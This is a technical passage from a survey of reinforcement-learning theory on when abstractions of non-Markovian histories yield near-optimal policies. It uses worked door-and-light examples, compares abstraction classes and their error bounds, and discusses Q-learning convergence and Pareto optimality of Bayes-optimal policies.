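A policy can be near-optimal at the start but far from optimal at a later history. Suppose a robot walks up to a door at step 1 and gets no reward. A light beside the door is green with probability 0.99 and red with probability 0.01. At step 2 the robot goes either through the door or around the building. If it goes through on green, it gets reward 1 at that step and every later one. If it goes through on red, it falls down a shaft and gets 0 forever. If it goes around, it gets 0.9 per step forever, whatever the color of the light.

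The map $\psi$ records where the robot is but drops the colour of the light, so it merges the green and the red history into one state, "door". A robot can fall down the shaft only once, so suppose the data come from many runs, in which the robot chose between the two actions at the door by tossing a coin. Then $B$ gives the green history a weight of 0.99 for both actions. In the surrogate, going through has value 0.99 and going around has value 0.9. The surrogate's optimal policy therefore goes through, and its value at the door is only 0.01 below the highest value possible in any environment.

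| History at the door | Value in the surrogate | True value of the uplifted policy | Optimal value | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green light | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red light | 0.99 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The value gap at the red history is 0.9, so the policy is not uniformly ε-optimal for any smaller ε. It still meets the weaker criteria. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its gap at the start is $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 0.008$. It is also asymptotically 0-optimal, because a robot at the bottom of the shaft has no better option, so its gap there is zero. Majeed notes this weakness of the long-run conditions, which an agent can meet by jumping into a trap where nothing better is available.

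The surrogate can be even less accurate if the data come from a careful operator who watches the light and goes through only on green. Every recorded passage through the door then ended well, so $B$ gives the green history weight 1 for that action. In the surrogate, going through has value 1 and no action at the door leads to the shaft. Both would hold even if the light were red half the time, and the uplifted policy would then send the robot down the shaft in half of all runs.

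The merged histories in this example have different optimal actions, but Hutter's counterexample shows that merging can be unsafe even when histories have the same optimal action. It has two underlying situations, 0 and 1, and two actions. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1/6 in situation 0 and 1 in situation 1, and always leads to situation 0. Action $\beta$ gives a reward of 0 in situation 0 and 1/2 in situation 1, and leads to either situation with equal probability. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so $\alpha$ is better in both situations.

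Suppose the two situations are merged and the agent gathers data by repeating each action for long stretches. While it repeats $\alpha$, it is nearly always in situation 0, so $\alpha$ appears to give a reward of 1/6. While it repeats $\beta$, it spends half its time in each situation, so $\beta$ appears to give 1/4. The surrogate's optimal policy therefore takes $\beta$ everywhere, and the uplifted policy has a gap of 1/2 in situation 1. If the weights did not depend on the action, $\alpha$ would appear better. Hutter's example works for every $\gamma$ below 2/5, and similar examples exist for all other values.

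### The case for checking every history

In a finite ergodic MDP, each policy has a stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time it spends in each state. These shares are natural weights for averaging errors. Majeed objects that a general environment may have no such distribution, and that it is hard even to define one over histories that never recur.

This objection is not conclusive, because discounting supplies another distribution. One can weight each history by the discounted probability that the policy visits it:

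$$d^\pi(h) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\,t-1}\, P^\pi_\mu(h_t = h)$$

for a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$. These weights sum to 1 in every environment, with or without traps. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use them to measure errors over infinitely many histories.

The more serious difficulty is that any such distribution belongs to a particular policy. The data reflect the behaviour policy, while the losses depend on where the uplifted policy goes. Suppose two corridors lead to the door. The light is always green for a robot that comes by the left corridor and always red for one that comes by the right, and the right corridor pays 0.1 at step 1. The map records neither the corridor nor the colour. The behaviour policy took the right corridor in 1 per cent of runs and tossed a coin at the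 door, so the surrogate values at the door are the same as before. At the start, with $\gamma = 0.9$, they are

$$\bar q(\text{start}, \text{left}) = 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891, \qquad \bar q(\text{start}, \text{right}) = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.891 = 0.901$$

The uplifted policy takes the right corridor to collect the small reward, then goes through the door on red. Its true value is 0.01, while the optimal value is 0.9. A history that made up 1 per cent of the data at the door occurs in every run of this policy. Averaging with $d^\pi$ for the uplifted policy $\pi$ would reveal the failure, but one can compute those weights only after the surrogate has produced $\pi$, and only by knowing or sampling the true environment. A bound that holds at every history applies to any policy the surrogate produces.

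The average loss over a state is also a poor guide to the loss at any one history in it. If the average loss is $\eta$, the loss at a history with weight $b$ can be as large as $\eta/b$. In the version with the random light, going through loses 0.009 on average and the red history has weight 0.01, so the loss at that history can be as large as 0.9. Hutter runs into the same obstacle in an attempted proof, where he can bound a policy's average loss within a state but cannot rule out a large loss at an unlikely history.

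A trap makes such a loss permanent, and the agent cannot correct the map afterwards. If the robot could climb out of the shaft after one step and then collect 0.9 per step, the value of falling in would be $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and the gap at the red history would be 0.09 instead of 0.9.

Near-optimality at every history also matters in practice. If an agent learns its surrogate during a single run, it switches to the uplifted policy at whatever history the behaviour policy has reached, which may be one the uplifted policy would never have produced.

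### Where the uniform test is too strict

In the corridor example, a policy that takes the left corridor and always goes through the door never makes a mistake, but it fails the uniform test because of what it would do on red. This fault has no consequences if the robot always starts at the beginning, follows its own policy and executes its actions without error.

For such an agent, the gap only needs to be at most ε at every history the policy reaches with positive probability. The two tests differ on fewer histories as randomness increases. If the agent explores by giving each action a small positive probability at every history, it can reach every history that is possible in the environment. The uniform test then adds only histories that the environment never produces, and these can safely be ignored.

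Testing only the starting value is weaker still, because a rare failure counts only in proportion to its frequency. But in tasks that restart many times, this test can favour the better policy. In the version with the random light, a robot that cannot see the colour must either always go through or always go around. Going around has a gap of 0.1 on green and 0 on red, so it is uniformly 0.1-optimal, while going through is not. But going around loses an average of $0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.099$ at the door, eleven times as much as going through. If falling down the shaft is no worse than its reward implies, the robot should go through.

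The failure of the uniform test in this case is best blamed on the map. If the map kept the colour of the light, it would have one more state, and the surrogate's optimal policy would have a gap of zero at both histories. The uniform test is therefore most useful when someone can still refine the map. When the map is fixed, minimising the worst-case gap can sacrifice reward in nearly every run to avoid a rare loss.

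The uniform test also assumes one fixed environment $\mu$. An agent that doesn't know $\mu$ cannot compute its value gaps, and Hutter concedes that the conditions of his theorem on merging histories cannot be verified in practice. A guarantee for one environment also doesn't carry over to a slightly different one. Mustakim and Lehnert describe a game in which an agent on an infinite grid looks for a goal and observes only whether its last move brought it closer ("warm") or not ("cold"). In training it starts within three steps of the goal, and in testing it starts further away. The rules are the same, but after two warm moves the agent is at most one step from the goal in training and may be a hundred steps away in testing. The probabilities of what comes next therefore differ after the same history, so the test is a different $\mu$ that a uniform guarantee for the training environment doesn't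 cover.

### What recent work on partial observation uses instead

The same problem arises in partially observable MDPs when the agent keeps an "agent state", a summary that it updates from the previous summary, its latest action and the latest observation. An agent state is an abstraction in the sense above. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, judge a policy by its starting value, averaged over a given distribution of initial states. They compare the policy either with the best policy that uses the whole history or with the best one in a restricted class, such as policies that take a fixed action in each agent state.

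The best policy that takes a fixed action in each abstract state can still be far from optimal. In one example, an agent moves along a row of cells, each one of two colours, and sees only the colour of its current cell. The right action moves it forward one cell, and the wrong one returns it to the start. The best policy with a fixed action for each colour repeatedly gets two steps right and the third wrong. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is about 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that counts its steps can choose correctly every time and has value 1.

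Even the best policy in a class is hard to find. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) notes that dynamic programming over agent states, the usual way to solve an MDP, cannot find it in general. One can instead plan over joint probability distributions of hidden states and agent states, but *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) describes this as intractable for all but small toy problems.

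Many algorithms therefore treat the agent state as Markovian, as the surrogate construction does. One is Q-learning, which estimates action values directly from experience. Sinha and Mahajan report that it converges to the optimal action values of an MDP whose rewards and transitions are averages over the hidden states, weighted by how often the agent encounters them under the behaviour policy. The limit therefore depends on the behaviour policy, which it would not do in a true MDP. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other under this policy, which excludes traps.

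To bound the loss of a policy found this way, Sinha and Mahajan return to a condition on every history. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the largest error in the surrogate's expected reward at any history at step $t$, and $\delta_t$ the largest error in its next-state probabilities (the sum of the absolute differences). Let $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ be the discounted averages of these errors over time. With values between 0 and 1, their bound gives

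$$V^*_\mu(h_1) - V^\pi_\mu(h_1) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

This bounds the starting value, but its premise covers all histories, so the same argument applies from any later history, using the errors from that step on. If the errors are small at every step, the policy is uniformly near-optimal. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) also uses a worst-case premise. It covers agents that estimate the hidden state and act as if the estimate were correct, and it measures the estimation error at the worst history of each time step.

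Such bounds can be very loose. For the door with the random light, the surrogate's errors at the red history are 0.99 for the reward and 1.98 for the next-state probabilities. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is about 1.8, which is uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1, while the actual gap at the start is 0.008. Averaging the errors over the two colours, weighted by frequency, reduces them to a fiftieth of their size at the red history.

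Mustakim and Lehnert take averages of this kind, and so allow large errors at histories that the agent rarely visits. They show that if an agent has learned to act nearly optimally at the histories it has seen and acts arbitrarily at all others, the unseen histories add at most their discounted share of visits divided by $1-\gamma$ to the loss at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1. If that share is 0.1 per cent and $\gamma = 0.9$, they add at most 0.01. The share can be measured under the learned policy or the optimal one, but not under the behaviour policy. Mustakim and Lehnert add that an agent can learn to be near-optimal at all histories only if its map has finitely many states, because it sees only finitely many states in finite time.

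## Which abstractions are proved to yield near-optimal policies?

Any map from histories to states gives a surrogate MDP with an exact solution, so a guarantee for the uplifted policy requires a condition on the map. The known conditions all limit how much two histories mapped to the same state may differ. The strictest limits differences in what can happen next, while the looser ones limit only differences in optimal values and good actions.

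| What histories in the same state share | Bound on the value gap at every history | At γ = 0.9 | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| next-state probabilities within $\varepsilon_1$, expected rewards within $\varepsilon_2$ | $2\varepsilon_2 + \gamma\varepsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$ | $2\varepsilon_2 + 9\varepsilon_1$ | $2\varepsilon_2 + 99\varepsilon_1$ |
| optimal action values within ε | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 200 ε | 20,000 ε |
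| optimal value within ε, same best action | none, unless ε = 0 | – | – |
| optimal value within ε, same best action, same set of nearly best actions | $(1+3\gamma)\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 370 ε | 39,700 ε |

In the last three rows, ε is a difference in value on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the gap. The factors are the same on the original papers' scale, where values run up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. A factor of 370 means that the bound is empty unless ε is below 1/370, or about 0.0027. (On the papers' scale, which runs to 10 at γ = 0.9, that is 0.027.)

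### Nearly equal transitions and rewards

Majeed calls a map an ε-MDP abstraction if any two histories $h$ and $h'$ in the same state satisfy, for every action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} \big|\mu_\psi(s' \mid h,a) - \mu_\psi(s' \mid h',a)\big| \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad \big|r(h,a) - r(h',a)\big| \le \varepsilon_2$$

If both tolerances are zero, the states form a true MDP, and Hutter proves that its optimal values are those of the original environment. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between $\bar q(s,a)$ and $Q^*(h,a)$ over all histories $h$ in $s$. The immediate rewards and next-state probabilities agree, so any difference comes only from later values, which are discounted by $\gamma$. Hence $\delta \le \gamma\delta$, which is possible only if $\delta = 0$.

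When the tolerances are positive, the surrogate averages over the histories in each state, so its errors at any one history are at most $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. The bound in the table then follows from Sinha and Mahajan's bound in the previous section. If both tolerances are 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the gap is at most 0.11.

Hutter gives examples of problems that reduce to an MDP in this way. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the position is enough to serve as the state. In a bandit, the state can be a record of how often each arm has given a reward. In a partially observable MDP, it can be the probability of each hidden state given the history. The bandit and the partially observable MDP usually need infinitely many states.

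### Nearly equal action values

A looser condition ignores what happens next and looks only at how good each action is:

$$\big|Q^*(h,a) - Q^*(h',a)\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and all } h, h' \text{ in the same state}$$

Majeed calls such a map an ε-QDP abstraction, for "Q-uniform decision process". Hutter's bound for it takes three steps. Let $\delta$ again be the largest difference between $\bar q(s,a)$ and $Q^*(h,a)$. The surrogate's reward for an action is an average of the true rewards, with the dispersion distribution $B$ as weights, and its later values are off by at most $\delta$. So $\bar q(s,a)$ lies within $\gamma\delta$ of the average of $Q^*(\cdot,a)$ over the state. Every term in that average lies within ε of $Q^*(h,a)$, and therefore

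$$\delta \le \gamma\delta + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Next, let $\tilde a$ be the surrogate's best action. Its estimated value is at least as high as the estimated value of the truly best action, and each estimate is off by at most $\delta$, so the agent loses at most $2\delta$ by taking $\tilde a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. The lemma that bounds the value gap in terms of this one-step loss adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the gap is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

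The proof does not depend on the weights $B$, so the bound holds whatever policy gathered the data. In the earlier door example, going through is worth 1 on green and 0 on red, so a map with a small ε must distinguish the two lights. Data from a careful operator can then no longer distort the surrogate.

Hutter also gives an example in which the condition holds exactly although the states are far from Markovian. It has four observations, which we can call W, X, Y and Z, and the agent's actions make no difference. At γ = 0.9 the figures are:

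| Observation | Reward | Next observation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.237 | X or Y, equally likely | 0.474 |
| X | 0 | Y | 0.474 |
| Y | 0.763 | W or Z, equally likely | 0.526 |
| Z | 1 | W | 0.526 |

The map merges W with X and Y with Z. After W, the process stays in the same merged state half the time, but after X it never does. An MDP abstraction would have to separate W from X, but their values are equal, so the merged states are safe with ε = 0.

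Majeed also lists variants that normalise the action values before comparing them. One compares only how much each action loses relative to the best, which does not guarantee a near-optimal policy even if the losses agree exactly. Suppose going around the building is worth 0.9 on green and 0.4 on red, and going through is worth 0.6 on green and 0.1 on red. Going through loses 0.3 under either light. If the operator went through on green and around on red, the surrogate values are 0.6 for going through and 0.4 for going around. The uplifted policy therefore goes through and has a gap of 0.3 under both lights.

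### Nearly equal value and the same best action

An agent needs to know which action is best, but it may not need to know exactly how bad the others are. Hutter therefore considers ε-VDP abstractions, which merge two histories if they have the same best action and their optimal values differ by at most ε.

With ε = 0 the condition is enough. The optimal value is then the same throughout each state. In the surrogate, the shared best action achieves exactly this value, and no other action can average more than it. The true optimal values therefore solve the surrogate's equations, and those equations have only one solution. (An action can tie with the best one if its weights leave out the histories at which it is bad. The policy is safe if ties go to the shared best action.)

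For positive ε, Hutter proved that the surrogate's state values are within $3\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the true optimal values, but left open whether the uplifted policy is near-optimal. Jan Leike found a counterexample, which appears in *Extreme state aggregation beyond Markov decision processes* (2016), the journal version of Hutter's paper.

A change to the door example is enough to show the problem. Let the two routes have these values:

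| Light | Going around | Going through |
|---|---|---|
| green | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| red | 0.90 | 0 |

Going around is best under both lights, and the optimal values differ by 0.02, so a map with ε = 0.02 may merge the two lights. Suppose the operator went through on green and around on red. Then going through has value 0.91 in the surrogate, and going around has value 0.90. The uplifted policy therefore goes through, and on red its gap is 0.9. Replacing 0.92 and 0.91 with 0.9002 and 0.9001 reduces ε to 0.0002 but leaves the gap at 0.9, so no fixed multiple of ε can bound the gap.

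The surrogate's value for the merged state is still accurate at 0.91, which is within 0.01 of the optimal value under either light. The error is in the value of going through on red, which neither the optimal value nor the best action shows.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier. Hutter shows that if a policy takes the same action at all histories mapped to the same state, and its values at those histories differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then its values in the surrogate are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones. The difficulty arises only when the surrogate is used to compare this policy with actions whose data come from other histories.

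### A buffer around the best action

The class ε-VADP in *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* adds a requirement that excludes this failure. Let

$$\mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon'}(h) = \{a : V^*(h) - Q^*(h,a) \le \varepsilon'\}, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{1+3\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

be the set of actions that lose at most $\varepsilon'$ at $h$. An abstraction is ε-VADP if any two histories in the same state have optimal values within ε of each other, the same best action and the same set $\mathcal{A}_{\varepsilon'}$. At γ = 0.9, $\varepsilon'$ is 37 times ε. In the modified door example with ε = 0.0002, it is 0.0074. Going through loses only 0.0001 on green and so belongs to the set there, but on red it loses 0.9 and does not. The map must therefore keep the lights apart.

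The proof shows that the surrogate never prefers an action outside the shared set. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the average of $Q^*(h,a)$ over the state, weighted by $B$, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between $\bar q$ and $\bar Q$. Let $M$ be the highest optimal value in the state.

- The shared best action has a true average of at least $M - \varepsilon$, so its surrogate value is at least $M - \varepsilon - \delta$.
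- An action outside the set loses more than $\varepsilon'$ at every history in the state, so its surrogate value is below $M - \varepsilon' + \delta$.

The bad action therefore cannot win if $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon + 2\delta$. The paper shows that $\delta \le 2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and inserting this gives exactly the $\varepsilon'$ in the definition. Every action of the uplifted policy then loses at most $\varepsilon'$, and the lemma from action losses to value gaps gives

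$$V^*(h) - V^\pi(h) \le \frac{\varepsilon'}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1+3\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

To guarantee a gap of 0.01 at γ = 0.9, ε has to be about 0.000027.

A small change to the proof tightens this bound. The paper compares the surrogate's value of each next state with the optimal value at one representative history, and then allows another ε for moving to the other histories in that state. This second allowance is unnecessary. Because the best action is shared, the largest $\bar Q$ in a state lies between the lowest and the highest optimal value there, and so within ε of the optimal value at every history. The surrogate's value is within $\delta$ of that largest $\bar Q$. Hence

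$$\delta \le \gamma(\delta + \varepsilon), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

which is half the paper's figure. A buffer of $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is then wide enough, and the gap of a policy found with this narrower buffer is at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The factor falls from 370 to 190 at γ = 0.9, and from 39,700 to 19,900 at γ = 0.99. The same inequality improves Hutter's bound on the surrogate's state values from $3\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or from 300 ε to 10 ε at γ = 0.9.

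Majeed's thesis had conjectured a closely related result and tested it by experiment. The experiments generated random ergodic MDPs, merged states with similar values and the same nearly best actions, and built surrogates with a range of sampling distributions. No run produced a counterexample. This is modest evidence for a claim about all environments, since ergodic MDPs contain no traps and a random search may miss the particular mismatch in the data that causes the failure at the door. The 2021 proof settles the question for a sufficiently wide buffer, but its state count has one more factor of the number of actions than Majeed conjectured.

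The width of the buffer matters. In the example with ε = 0.02, going through on green loses 0.01. A buffer of 0.005 would leave only "around" in the set under both lights, and the map could still merge the two lights.

### How many states are enough?

Conditions on values, unlike conditions on transitions, allow a grid of fixed size to sort all of an environment's histories, however many observations the environment has. This is possible because values always lie between 0 and 1. Hutter calls this extreme state aggregation.

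The simplest version divides the range of each action value into intervals and puts two histories in the same state if all their action values fall into the same intervals. To guarantee a gap of at most ε, the intervals must have width $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2/2$. With $A$ actions, the number of states is then at most

$$\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\right)^A$$

This bound holds for every environment with $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, with or without traps. Hutter states it with a 3 instead of the 2, and the 2021 paper points out the improvement.

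The exponent $A$ comes from recording a separate value for every action. A map that recorded only the optimal value and the best action would need a number of states merely proportional to $A$, which is why Hutter hoped that such maps would work. The ε-VADP map also records which of the other $A-1$ actions are nearly best. There are $2^{A-1}$ possibilities, so the bound becomes

$$\frac{(1+3\gamma)\,A\,2^{A-1}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}$$

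For a gap of 0.1 at γ = 0.9, the bounds are as follows. The last row uses binary choices, which are explained below.

| What the map records | 4 actions | 16 actions |
|---|---|---|
| every action value | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{52}$ |
| value, best action, nearly best actions | 118,400 | $1.9 \times 10^{9}$ |
| the same, with binary choices | about 165,000 | about 1.2 million |

With two actions, the ε-VADP bound is 14,800 states. The bound applies even to the environment from Hutter's 2000 paper where longer runs of zeros make more reward available, although no finite set of states can describe that environment. An agent can use the states to choose well, but not to predict what will happen.

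These results prove that a suitable map exists, but computing it requires the optimal action values, and anyone who has those can already act optimally. Hutter replies that the result matters to an agent that searches a large set of candidate maps. If one of them approximately captures the optimal action values, the agent can use it without checking whether its states are Markovian.

Hutter outlines how such a search could work with unlimited data. The agent compares a coarse map with a finer one that splits its states. If the surrogate of the finer map has the same optimal values and policy on both halves of every split, the coarse map is preferable because it is smaller. Otherwise the distinction may matter, and the agent keeps it. In the door example, splitting the merged state by the colour of the light would give two very different values for going through, provided the data include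 attempts on red. With finite data the agent can only compare estimates, and Hutter left an algorithm with guarantees for that case to future work.

### Merging actions as well as histories

In a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, going up on one side corresponds to going right on the other. A map of histories alone can't use this symmetry, because the best actions on the two sides have different names. Majeed therefore studies homomorphisms, which map each history-action pair to an abstract state-action pair. Majeed requires the abstract state to depend only on the history, since otherwise the agent's current state would depend on the action it is about to take.

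The results for merging history-action pairs parallel those for merging histories. If the abstract pairs form an MDP, the uplifted policy is exactly optimal. If all history-action pairs merged into one abstract pair have optimal values within ε of each other, the policy's optimality gap is at most $4\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This proof also counts the spread of values within a pair twice. Hutter's argument still applies and tightens the bound to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ if every abstract action stands for at least one real action at each history, which uplifting already requires. For maps that preserve only the optimal value, Majeed proves that, under an extra condition on the weights, the abstract policy selects the best actions in the exact case, but gives no bound on the gap in the approximate case.

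Majeed uses a grid to show that a map that preserves action values can be smaller than one that preserves transitions. In one cell, "up" and "down" swap their effects, and the rewards change so that each action keeps its old value. The cell's transitions are now quite different from those of its mirror image, so a transition-preserving map has to separate the two cells, while a value-preserving map can still merge them. Repeating the change across one half of the grid makes any transition-preserving map about as large as the original problem, but the value-preserving map stays at about half that size.

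### Splitting an action into binary choices

The bounds above grow exponentially with the number of actions. Majeed avoids this by replacing each action with a sequence of yes-or-no choices. With 16 actions, each action gets a four-digit binary code. The agent chooses one digit at a time, and a program between the agent and the environment stores the digits. Until the code is complete, the program repeats the last observation with a reward of 0. It then sends the action to the environment and passes the real observation and reward back to the agent.

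If a code has $d$ digits, the discount factor per digit must be $\lambda = \gamma^{1/d}$, so that a whole action is still discounted by γ. Majeed proves that the optimal values of the two choices for the last digit then rank the two remaining actions as the original optimal values do. The proof also shows that, at an earlier digit, the optimal value of a choice is proportional to the highest original value among the actions still available after it. A near-optimal policy for the binary problem is therefore near-optimal in the original one.

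The drawback is a longer sequence of decisions. For 16 actions and γ = 0.9, λ is about 0.974, and the effective horizon for a tolerance of 0.01 grows from 44 steps to 175. Those 175 steps still cover only about 44 real actions, but a planner has to look four times as many decisions ahead.

In return, the agent never has more than two actions, and the factor $A\,2^{A-1}$ in the state count shrinks to 4. The bound for ε-VADP maps becomes

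$$\frac{16\,\big(\lceil \log_2 A \rceil + 1 - \gamma\big)^3}{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound grows with the cube of the number of digits. Majeed and Hutter earlier applied binary choices to the grid of action values, with a bound that grows with the sixth power. The binary version is slightly worse than the direct one for four actions (see the table), but better by a factor of more than a thousand for 16. The 2021 paper suggests that this bound might be the best possible but does not prove a matching lower bound.

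### When does Q-learning converge?

So far the surrogate was given. Q-learning never builds one. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and seeing reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the agent makes the update

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\big]$$

where α is a step size that shrinks over time. In an MDP, the average effect of this update depends only on $s$ and $a$. On a non-Markovian abstraction it also depends on the history, so the target could keep moving.

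Majeed proves that the estimates nevertheless converge to the true optimal action values, with probability 1, if those values are exactly the same at all histories in a state. Each history has its own average update, but all these updates have the same fixed point, $Q^*$. Apart from noise that averages out, each update also reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Convergence therefore doesn't depend on the order in which the histories occur or on whether the environment changes over time. The condition is also necessary for reaching $Q^*$, because a table with one entry per state and action can't hold different values for two histories in the same state.

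The theorem also needs an exploration condition. Majeed assumes that the sequence of abstract states is ergodic, so that the agent can reach every state repeatedly, and that the step sizes for each state-action pair sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Step sizes of $1/n$ at the $n$-th visit satisfy the step-size condition if the agent tries every action in every abstract state infinitely often, which does not require any history to recur. Hutter's version estimates the surrogate by counting transitions, which requires somewhat more exploration. It is sufficient, but not necessary, that each state-action pair's share of all steps does not approach zero.

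Requiring an agent to keep returning to every abstract state restores part of what ergodicity provides in an ordinary MDP, along with part of its restriction. Under Majeed's condition, the abstract state determines the optimal value, so such an agent keeps returning to histories with the highest optimal value, and no mistake can have permanently cut it off from them. The theorem allows environments that never repeat, but it doesn't provide a way for an agent to learn about a trap within a single lifetime.

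Majeed tested the theorem in two environments, both with γ = 0.9. The first was the process with observations W, X, Y and Z. The estimates started in the wrong order, at 0.8 for the merged state W/X and 0.3 for Y/Z. Averaged over 40 runs, they converged to the true values, 0.474 and 0.526.

In the second environment, the agent has to enter the right one of two keys. The state records whether there have been zero, one, or at least two rejections since the last accepted key. The right key works with a probability equal to the share of keys accepted so far, or 0.01 if that is higher. The dynamics depend on the entire past, and no finite set of hidden states can reproduce them. Majeed chose the rewards to offset the changing probability. The right key gives a smaller immediate reward when it is more likely to work, so its value stays constant.

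If we rescale Majeed's rewards from [−3, 3] to [0, 1], the right key is worth 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50 in the three states, and the wrong key between 0.45 and 0.47. Over 50 runs, Q-learning again converged to the correct values. The environment also shows that the theorem does not require ergodicity under every policy. An agent that always enters the wrong key never returns to the first state, but one that keeps trying both keys does.

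Both tests confirm a theorem in cases built to satisfy its premise exactly, so they provide little evidence about maps that satisfy it only approximately. Majeed leaves that case open and warns that Q-learning with approximate values sometimes diverges. Sinha and Mahajan partly answer the question for partially observable MDPs with a fixed behaviour policy, giving conditions under which Q-learning converges to a surrogate's optimal values. Hutter's bound covers every surrogate, so if the optimal action values within each state differ by at most ε, the resulting policy has a gap of at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ at every history.

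## Can one policy be called optimal across all environments at once?

The bounds for abstractions compare a policy with the optimum in one fixed environment. In a class of environments, there may be no policy that is optimal in all of them, as with the pair of environments in the heaven and hell example. A rich class contains many such pairs. Calling a policy optimal for the whole class therefore requires deciding which losses in some environments are acceptable in return for gains in others.

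### Pareto optimality

One way out is to allow no trade at all, and to reject a policy only if another one is at least as good everywhere. A policy $\pi$ is Pareto optimal in a class if no policy $\pi'$ dominates it, that is, if no $\pi'$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi'}_\nu(h_1) \ge V^{\pi}_\nu(h_1) \quad \text{for every environment } \nu \text{ in the class}$$

with a strict inequality for at least one $\nu$. As before, $h_1$ is the empty history.

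Suppose the agent in the heaven and hell example can also wait, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves it at the start. A policy that waits once and then takes $\alpha$ has value 0 in $\mu_1$ and $\gamma$ in $\mu_2$. Taking $\alpha$ at once has values 0 and 1, so it dominates the policy that waits, which is therefore not Pareto optimal. None of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the coin flip dominates another.

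Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a Bayes-optimal policy always passes this test. The proof starts from the Bayes mixture $\xi$, which averages the environments of a class with positive weights $w_\nu$ that sum to 1:

$$\xi(o_1 r_1 \ldots o_t r_t \mid a_1 \ldots a_t) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(o_1 r_1 \ldots o_t r_t \mid a_1 \ldots a_t)$$

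The weights are the prior. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it is optimal in $\xi$. Since the mixture's probability for each history is a weighted average of the probabilities in the individual environments, the same goes for values at the start:

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_1) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu(h_1)$$

If the mixture gives weight 0.7 to $\mu_1$ and 0.3 to $\mu_2$, taking $\beta$ has value 0.7 and taking $\alpha$ has value 0.3, so the Bayes-optimal policy takes $\beta$. An agent that knew its environment would get value 1 in either one, which is 0.3 more on average than the Bayes-optimal policy gets.

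No policy dominates the Bayes-optimal one. A policy that did would have a strictly higher value in $\xi$, because that value is a weighted sum of the policy's values in each environment and every weight is positive. But no policy has a higher value in $\xi$ than the Bayes-optimal one.

### Why every policy passes the test

Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as necessary for an agent that aims to be optimal. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class of environments that contains all the computable ones, meaning those that a computer program can simulate. Leike extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

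Suppose that $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$. Then the two must act differently at some history that $\pi$ can produce. Take a shortest such history $h'$, and say that it ends just before step $k$. For each policy the action probabilities at $h'$ sum to 1, so some action $\alpha$ is more likely under $\pi$ than under $\pi'$. Now construct an environment $\mu$ as follows:

- While the agent takes the actions recorded in $h'$, it receives the observations and rewards recorded there. If it departs from them, its reward is 0 forever.
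- If the agent gets to the end of $h'$ and takes $\alpha$, its reward is 1 forever. If it takes any other action there, its reward is 0 forever.

Before step $k$ the two policies behave identically, so they expect the same reward up to that point and reach the end of $h'$ with the same probability $p > 0$. Rewards from step $k$ on carry a total weight of $\gamma^{k-1}$, and therefore

$$V^\pi_\mu(h_1) - V^{\pi'}_\mu(h_1) = \gamma^{k-1}\, p\, \big[\pi(\alpha \mid h') - \pi'(\alpha \mid h')\big] > 0$$

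So $\pi'$ is worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$ and does not dominate it. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and two deterministic policies first differ at step 10, each beats the other by $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ in some environment.

The environment $\mu$ is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because a program for it only has to store $h'$ and $\alpha$. *Bad Universal Priors* calls such environments the "buddies" of $\pi$. These environments need only finitely many hidden states, so the result also holds in much smaller classes, such as all finite partially observable MDPs. Even a policy that tries to minimize its reward is Pareto optimal in these classes.

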